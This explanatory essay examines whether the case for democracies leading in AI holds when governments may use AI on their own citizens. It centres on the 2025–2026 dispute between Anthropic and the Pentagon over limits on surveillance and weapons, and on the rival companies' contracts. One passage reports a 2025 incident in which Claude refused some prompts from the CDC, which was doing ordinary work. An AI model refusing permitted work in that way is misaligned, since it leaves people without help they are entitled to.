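# Does the case for democratic leadership in AI survive governments using AI on their own citizens?

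## The argument that democracies must lead in AI

According to the democratic-lead argument, AI companies should supply democratic governments because autocracies would otherwise gain the advantage in AI and misuse it. The American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each made a version of this argument since 2024, as they opened up to defence and intelligence work. The argument concerns foreign rivals, especially China, but it depends on the assumption that a democratic government will not use the same tools against its own population.

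Inward use, meaning a government's use of AI to watch, influence or coerce the people it governs, calls that assumption into question. The issue became practical in 2025–2026, when Anthropic and the US government fell out over usage limits, a supplier's rules against certain uses of its model. The supplier is the company that provides the model, directly or through a contractor, and the government client is the government or agency that buys or uses it.

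### Where the argument comes from

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, published a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*. According to Lawfare's summary, he expected AI to be able to automate complex knowledge work as soon as 2027, and thought that whichever of the United States and China first reached "superintelligence" would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the *Washington Post* of a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI. GZERO Media (2024) remarked that the argument was not new.

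Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, turned the argument into a strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected AI to improve human health more or less by default, but saw no comparable reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. If anything, he thought it would help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argued that democracies needed the upper hand by the time "powerful AI" arrived. He used the term for a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at once.

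Amodei called his plan the "entente strategy", after a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, build up AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then use its lead to gain military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to any country willing to support the coalition. Eventually even the worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and take the offer. A temporary lead might be enough, since democracies might turn it into a durable one. He added that all this would require close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, but he wrote little else in the essay about why a company should work for a government.

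OpenAI (2024) made the same argument in plainer terms on 24 October 2024, the day the White House released a memorandum on AI and national security. It said that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development" and then described its partnerships with government. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cyber defence, and hoped to do more in logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. Its policies at the time forbade using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. In the statement, OpenAI promised oversight and respect for individual rights but did not mention surveillance.

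In 2018 Google published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The company revised the principles on 4 February 2025, and Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that both promises were gone. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, found that the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" had disappeared from the page. When they asked about it, a spokesperson sent them a new company blog post, *Responsible AI*. In that post, Google wrote "We believe democracies should lead in AI development" and called for companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google introduced the revised principles "with that backdrop".

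In 2018 Google pledged not to work on surveillance that broke international norms, but its principles did not spell those norms out. A government could have argued that a lawful programme at home broke none of them. Still, while Google promised to weigh benefits against risks across its AI work, it ruled out weapons and norm-breaking surveillance whatever the benefits. Since 2025 it has promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess for each piece of work whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The new post has nothing specific on surveillance. Google cited democratic leadership as it gave up a limit that would have applied to democracies too, though this does not show that it wanted to sell surveillance tools.

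### The argument step by step

No company has set the argument out formally. The version below fits Amodei's essays closely, and the statements from OpenAI and Google more loosely.

1. Powerful AI gives whoever leads in it decisive power over everyone else.
2. Autocracies would use that power to repress their own people and to conquer or coerce other countries.
3. Democracies have safeguards that stop their governments from turning such power inward.
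4. Supplying democratic governments with AI adds to the democracies' lead.
5. Therefore AI companies should supply democratic governments.

The main source for premise 1 is Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which likens a country facing powerful AI without any of its own to mice at war with humans. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later that year, suggests that a three-year lag could put a country in the position of medieval swordsmen fighting Second World War marines.

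Amodei doubts that a state could rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter an enemy with powerful AI. Such AI might locate nuclear submarines, disable the satellites that detect launches, or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. It might also subdue a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without creating a moment when a nuclear response made sense. Defences may not keep pace with attacks, he argues, because they would require comparably powerful AI, and the leader may extend its lead as each generation of AI helps to build the next. He acknowledges that these are guesses about what such systems could do, but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

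The two halves of Premise 2, repression and conquest, support the conclusion unequally. The argument about repression is that existing dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could carry out the same orders without refusing. Amodei imagines drone swarms that follow every citizen, propaganda that adapts to one person over years, and surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who have never said so. His main example is China, which he ranks second to the United States in AI and which has already used AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs. The argument about conquest is simply that a state with such tools could use them on its neighbours.

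Arming democracies helps prevent conquest, but it does less for people who already live under an autocracy. Amodei points out that several evenly matched powers could each go on repressing their own populations. He answers that a coalition with a commanding lead could contain the autocracies and limit their abuses. That goal is far more ambitious than self-defence and would require more military AI.

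In support of premise 3, Amodei writes that democracies "normally" have safeguards against turning their armed forces and intelligence services on their own people. He gives two American examples. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, and allows warrants only on probable cause. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it.

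The Posse Comitatus Act and the Fourth Amendment work only as far as courts, legislatures, elections, inspectors and a free press can expose and stop what an executive does. Their scope is also limited. The Posse Comitatus Act restrains soldiers but not police officers or immigration agents, and Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation held in public without breaching the Fourth Amendment. Such recordings used to be of little use because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most of the population.

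Amodei thinks premise 3 could fail. He warns that AI may let governments bypass the safeguards, because the tools take so few people to operate, and that some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. This is why he would arm democracies only "within limits".

Premise 4 gets the least defence, perhaps because it looks obvious. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists the Pentagon's uses of Anthropic's model Claude, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. (The Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Doing these things better presumably makes an armed force stronger. But how much selling a model to an agency adds to the lead depends on what the agency does with it, and on whether the agency could have bought an equally good one elsewhere. Much of the entente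 strategy, including the chip controls and the secure supply chains, does not require the government to use AI.

### Three claims that often run together

"Democracies should lead in AI" can mean that democratic countries should lead in developing the technology or that their governments should have it. People also use it to mean that a given company should serve a given agency. Someone can consistently accept the claim about development and reject the claim about the company, because a country leads in AI when its laboratories, chip supply and industry are ahead, which can be true whether or not a particular firm has signed a particular contract.

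The case for a national lead in AI doesn't by itself justify government access to it. OpenAI made a further argument for access in its principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026. It wrote that "democratic accountability requires democratic capacity", arguing that officials with no access to powerful AI and no understanding of it can neither govern it well nor defend the country against adversaries who use it. This is a good reason for a democratic government to have AI, but it doesn't settle who should sell it, to which agency or for what purpose.

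The Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic did not leave the government without AI. The Pentagon signed agreements with other AI companies and left Anthropic out, the German broadcaster DW reported. More than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its main AI platform in the five months since launch. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued at the time that AI's strategic importance might make one firm's refusal a national security problem if there were no other AI companies, but that there are others.

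The gap can narrow, though. The same post relayed a report that Anthropic was then the only AI company integrated into the Pentagon's classified systems, so replacing it would be a nuisance. The government loses more when its only supplier refuses than when one of five does. And if every company declined because it expected another to step in, the government would get nothing. So the case for a particular company serving is strongest when the company is hard to replace, and it weakens as competitors catch up.

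The choice of agency matters as much as the choice of company. In July 2025 Anthropic agreed to prototype AI for the Defense Department under a contract worth up to $200 million, work that the democratic-lead argument supports fairly directly. Claude also reaches classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* noted that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses Palantir to track down migrants, and raised the concern that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy at home. The article gives no evidence that ICE used Claude for this. Even if ICE had, the need to stay ahead of China would hardly be a reason to supply an immigration agency. There might be other reasons, but people disagree about them.

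Both sides of the 2026 dispute stood to gain from blurring these claims. Robert Wiblin, an interviewer and writer on AI risk, observed that the Pentagon's defenders found it much easier to argue that government should have some influence over AI than to defend what the Pentagon had done. Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating an objection to one contract as a refutation of democratic leadership in general.

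### Why it persuaded people worried about safety

Many people in these companies came to AI because they feared that advanced systems would escape human control. Amodei reconciles that fear with defence work by arguing that a lead in AI would help democracies develop it safely. He thinks nobody can stop the technology, because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies paused. But if the democracies were a few years ahead, they could use some of that time to build powerful AI more carefully.

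Permanent dictatorship also concerned safety researchers because many of them give most weight to disasters that nobody can undo. A regime that no longer needs human enforcers could be very hard to overthrow. Companies also had a practical reason to work with the US government. It will have a large say in how any AI catastrophe unfolds, and a company that refuses to deal with it loses influence without stopping the government from getting AI.

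Many people in the same circles were unconvinced. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark acknowledged that the strategy was gaining support among people in national security, AI safety and technology, but called it fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. When Anthropic began selling to defence customers through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company could not guarantee how anyone used Claude on hardware it could neither control nor inspect. Tegmark objects to the race itself, but the problem raised in the forum post would remain even if the race were worth winning.

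### The premises that inward use threatens

A government's use of AI on its own citizens does not refute premises 1 and 2. An American agency using AI to watch Americans does not make China's government less repressive or its AI less dangerous.

Mass domestic surveillance with AI most directly challenges premise 3. Such surveillance means collecting or analysing information about a country's own residents at scale, without individual suspicion, though the parties dispute the exact boundary. If a democratic government does this, its safeguards have either failed or never covered the case. Safeguards can also fail without anyone repealing a law. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* concedes that oversight becomes nearly impossible when small teams with paper-era methods have to review systems running at machine speed.

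Premises 1 and 2 make this problem worse. Amodei fears AI in autocratic hands because it removes the people who might refuse an order, and it would remove them in Washington as well as in Beijing. The more powerful someone assumes AI to be when stressing the foreign danger, the greater the domestic danger they must accept, and the stronger the safeguards their argument needs. OpenAI accepts part of this. In its 2026 principles, it acknowledges that powerful AI in the hands of any government "risks concentrating power" and allows for narrowing, suspending or ending a partnership.

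Premise 4 is also weaker, but only for some sales. A model that helps an agency analyze the movements of its own country's residents adds little or nothing to a lead over China, but the same model may add a lot when used for foreign intelligence.

How much this weakens the conclusion depends on how strictly one reads premise 3. If it means that a democracy's safeguards reliably prevent the government from using AI on its own citizens, a single large, unchecked programme refutes it for that government. If it means only that democracies restrain themselves better than autocracies do, it can still hold for a government that abuses AI at home, provided that courts, legislators or voters can discover the abuse and stop it.

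## How the US government and Anthropic fell out over usage limits

Anthropic worked for the US government for about two years with limits on surveillance and weapons in place, and the Pentagon did not regard the limits as a security risk. The two sides fell out after the Pentagon decided that no supplier should have such limits. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which the judge set out the undisputed facts and ruled mostly for Anthropic. One can question the motives she attributed to officials, but both sides largely accept the dates, emails and contract terms below.

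### Two years of government work

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for this work than for its commercial customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

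Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The later argument was therefore about a term in a contract.

During this period, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's July 2025 contract was for two years and up to $200 million. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced it together with awards to Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI that had the same ceiling (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept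 had sued to obtain. In them, the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to military intelligence and "warfighting". A month after the awards, Anthropic agreed with the government's central purchasing agency to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

The government's lawyers later emphasized one incident from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign in the record that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

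### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

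Anthropic's competitors accepted the term for the same platform, GenAI.mil. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Google and xAI also removed some restrictions from their models, while OpenAI supplied the public version of ChatGPT with its standard guardrails. The companies may not have given up much. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that GenAI.mil was then handling unclassified work, for which the term was hardly relevant. The term mattered far more on the classified networks, where Claude was still the only model available.

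Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In a strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He did not name Anthropic or discuss surveillance of Americans.

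Hegseth justified the policy by citing the race with America's adversaries, which is also where the democratic-lead argument starts. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI follow human intentions. Amodei had concluded from the race that his company should serve the Pentagon, and Hegseth now cited it as a reason for suppliers to serve without conditions.

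### The emails between Amodei and Michael

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. They exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI had changed what was possible in ways existing law did not address. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January he told Michael that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise.

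Besides citing reliability, Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and erode the purpose of its founding. Better models might eventually remove most of the objection to autonomous weapons, which Amodei has said may prove critical to national defence. But they would strengthen the objection to surveillance, because although a more reliable model would collect less by accident, it would make deliberate mass surveillance more effective.

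Michael called the limits "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He saw no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", and asked the company to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. In a 15 February email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei answered that some of Anthropic's intent may have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". He objected that US law permits some domestic surveillance and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

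The Pentagon was also worried about how exceptions to the limits would work. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The court treated this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Still, an officer who had to call the company during an operation could reasonably see this as giving it a veto.

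Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought the job was wrong. Before the break, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael's position has also drawn scrutiny because his financial disclosures showed that he held stock in xAI, as The Next Web noted. This was a potential conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish why he took that position.

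### The meeting of 24 February and the two threats

By late February the Pentagon was preparing to replace Claude. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, and that the Pentagon had sped up talks with Google and OpenAI. Defence officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. The military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro.

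Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, the next day. According to Heck, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure.

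He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree to "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to produce what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without the limits.

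A supply chain risk designation is an official finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it excludes the supplier from certain government work. In 2010, Congress created the power that Hegseth later used, out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. The law defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the government normally reserves this kind of measure for companies such as China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky. The Defense Production Act has a closer precedent, since the Biden administration used it in 2023 to make AI developers hand over safety information, but forcing a company to hand over a product goes much further.

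Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory". The government would have to treat Claude as a danger to its most sensitive systems to designate Anthropic, but as essential to national security to invoke the Defense Production Act. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the danger lay in Anthropic's conditions rather than the software, and that getting Claude without those conditions would remove the danger. But the 2010 law is about sabotage, and if officials had feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, it would have been strange to order the company to supply it.

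### What each side said about surveillance

The Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract language on the night of 25 February. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the new language made "virtually no progress" because it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The Pentagon has not published the draft, so outsiders cannot check this. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

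In his statement, Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but wrote that "using these systems for mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values". If some such surveillance is currently legal, he argued, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was agencies buying commercially collected personal data from brokers, usually without a warrant. He said the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He did not accuse the Pentagon of having used Claude for this. He said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had not held back the military's adoption of its models.

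Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had posted the department's position earlier that day, and NOTUS quoted it in *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. Parnell wrote that the Pentagon had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he said was illegal. He wrote that it had no interest in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" either, but he did not call them illegal. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

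Parnell and Amodei both opposed mass surveillance of Americans, but they seem to have meant different things by it. Parnell implied that all of it is illegal, in which case "all lawful purposes" already excludes it and the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting Anthropic's limit. Amodei thought some of it is legal, so Parnell's promise did not necessarily cover the case that worried Anthropic most. Parnell did not mention purchased data. He also did not explain what "all lawful purposes" would include, as Toropin and O'Brien (2026) observed in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*.

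Anthropic did not define its limits precisely either. Amodei did not say how many people an agency would have to watch before surveillance became "mass", or how to treat a counterintelligence search through Americans' records. In its later court complaint, the company used the phrase "surveillance of Americans en masse". A Lawfare contributor who supported the lawsuit and called the government's action a gross abuse still thought the company's limits needed "some refinement".

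Parnell also refused to let a supplier set terms, an objection that would stand even if the two sides had agreed on a definition. Someone can oppose mass surveillance and still think a company should not write the rule against it. Michael made the same objection more harshly, accusing Amodei of wanting "to personally control the US Military". In the Senate, the Republican Thom Tillis said the Pentagon was handling the matter unprofessionally and that officials should listen to a company that turns down business because it fears the consequences. The Democrat Mark Warner called for Congress to pass binding rules on AI in national security.

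### The order of 27 February and the March designations

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it was trying to make the department obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. He said that if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, he would use the full power of the presidency against it, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

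A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said he was directing the department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from buying Claude for its accounts department. The court found nothing in the 2010 law that authorised such a broad ban.

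Agencies complied quickly, including many with no military role. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others stopped or suspended their use of it over the following days.

The Pentagon wrote down its reasons only afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. In it, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded an approval role in operations and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government later backed away from the first claim, conceding in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

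Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei another contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here". The judge found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. The email makes more sense if officials were using the designation as leverage, or if Hegseth and Michael were not coordinating, but the email alone doesn't show which.

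The letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. It legally barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems, as a contractor or a subcontractor. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered Claude only where they used it as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected. He also apologised for the tone of an internal post, leaked the day before, in which he had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI, and promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. On the same day, 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the prohibition to all contracts with defence companies.

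Anthropic sued on 9 March. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and it feared losing between half and all of its defence-related revenue if the measures stood. The California court has since found this designation unlawful, but a federal appeals court has upheld a parallel one under a different law.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of the break. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said that its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also said that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and that it opposed designating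 Anthropic. A writer for Tech Policy Press found the announcement perplexing, because the first two limits looked the same as those over which Anthropic's deal had failed.

The contract text that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and its limits on surveillance mostly refer back to existing law. Intelligence work involving private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment and a list of statutes, orders and directives. The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but the sentence continues "as consistent with these authorities", so it adds little to what the law already prohibits. OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract made this explicit, which is close to Parnell's position.

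OpenAI added two protections that a bare "any lawful use" term lacks. It says the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen the terms. It also runs the model on its own cloud deployment with its own safety filters, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. Anthropic had no comparable way to see how the Pentagon used Claude.

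Even an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, said the first wording left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways in which AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar. On 2 March OpenAI published two additional clauses. In the first, the parties agree that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

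These clauses address the example Amodei had given. On paper they go further than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because they omit the word "mass" and so might protect a single American from deliberate tracking. But they cover only intentional surveillance, and the first clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as permitting any surveillance the law allows. If that reading is right, the amendment adds little; otherwise, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of limit on lawful uses that Hegseth's memorandum and his post of 27 February both ruled out.

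Outsiders have struggled to establish what OpenAI and the Pentagon signed. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that the two had not yet formally signed the revision. That week The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages had raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. In September The Intercept (2026) published a Pentagon document containing a request for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft and that the executed agreement did not include that language. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, so either the Pentagon released the wrong document or OpenAI's account is incomplete.

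Google followed in late April. The Next Web reported that the company had confirmed a deal for classified work that permitted "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees urged it to refuse. An official in Michael's office confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Google has not published the contract, but eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quoted extracts obtained by the news site The Information. In the extracts, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

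The closing phrase about oversight may apply only to autonomous weapons. If it also applies to surveillance, the clause would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as a human supervised it. The clause also uses "should not", which is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's contract. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained of "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

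xAI's terms are the least well known. A defence official confirmed the agreement to Axios in February, and xAI did not respond to requests for comment.

| Supplier and date | General permission | Wording on surveillance of Americans | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Broad military and intelligence use, with exceptions | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
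| OpenAI, 28 February 2026 | "all lawful purposes" | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2 March 2026 | Same | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including with commercial data | OpenAI |
| Google, April 2026 | "any lawful government purpose" | "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance; possibly qualified by "appropriate human oversight" | The Next Web and eWeek |
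| xAI, February 2026 | "all lawful use" | None published | Axios |

Anthropic's competitors all accepted the general permission, and OpenAI and Google then negotiated what limits they could within it. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to uses the law allowed. On 1 May the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* listed eight companies that would supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use", among them OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The announcement does not mention limits on surveillance.

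## The view that elected governments, not companies, should set the limits

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, rejected Anthropic's limits partly on democratic grounds. In February 2026 he told reporters that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies work out the details. He said it was "not democratic" for a company to add "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications" and considered the country's existing surveillance laws "robust".

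Some people who hold this view dislike the administration and agree with Anthropic about surveillance. They still think a company that can block a government's lawful use of AI has replaced public rule with private rule, however good its reasons.

### Who answers to the voters

Palmer Luckey founded the defence company Anduril, so he has a commercial interest in being a supplier that governments find easy to work with. In an interview relayed by Angelo (2026) in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, he said that anyone who wants defence companies to be more selective about their customers than the law requires wants a "corporatocracy". He thinks this holds whoever is in the White House.

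His better argument is that someone has to define the limits. In a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he asked who would decide what counts as an autonomous weapon, or as a defensive use of one. Surveillance raises the same problem, because Anthropic left "mass" undefined and somebody has to decide what it covers. If the company decides, managers whom voters can't remove are making intelligence policy.

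In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026), Harvard law student David Gantt agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and calls the prospect of this administration using AI for domestic surveillance "harrowing". But he concludes that the limits "are not Anthropic's to draw". He argues that a new chief executive or board could quietly drop them, and that shareholders may want them dropped now that Anthropic has filed to go public.

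Gantt also worries that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress. He argues that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, nobody would have protested or held a hearing, and voters would have learned less about what the administration wanted from AI. He prefers what happened in the 1970s, when the Senate's Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, the public reacted, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

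This last argument is hard to test. Anthropic's limits were in effect for about two years with little public attention. But Congress had failed to stop agencies buying personal data from brokers long before any AI company set limits, and the public learned of the Pentagon's demand because Anthropic refused to drop its limits.

For people who hold this view, the democratic-lead argument survives. They read its third premise, that democracies have safeguards against using AI on their own citizens, as a claim about the whole system of elections, courts and Congress. In their view, if an agency abuses AI, citizens should sue, legislate or vote the government out, and companies should keep supplying it. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we have to trust in the democratic process" and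 that it would be "bad for society" if companies withdrew because they disliked who was in charge. An opinion piece published by Fox News argued that America could not "subcontract the high ground" when no executive in Beijing refuses the military. Its first request, however, was for Congress to forbid AI-enabled mass domestic surveillance without strict constitutional safeguards.

Altman also makes exceptions to this view. Semafor reported that, in a question session on X, he said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, but also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". A company that refuses a legal use based on its own reading of the Constitution is doing roughly what Anthropic did.

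Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, agrees with Luckey about democracy but bases his argument on power. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, no government will tolerate a private company that controls it and sets terms for the military. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position or the government "destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei". Wiblin replied that this may predict how powerful governments behave without justifying it. He added that a government that feared this would regulate the whole industry, whereas this one punished a single company and signed contracts with its rivals.

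Still, Thompson has found a real difficulty for Amodei. The first premise of the democratic-lead argument is that whoever leads in AI gains decisive power over everyone else, and that leader could be a company. Someone who accepts the premise has good reason to want public control of AI companies, and equally good reason to want control over the president who directs those companies.

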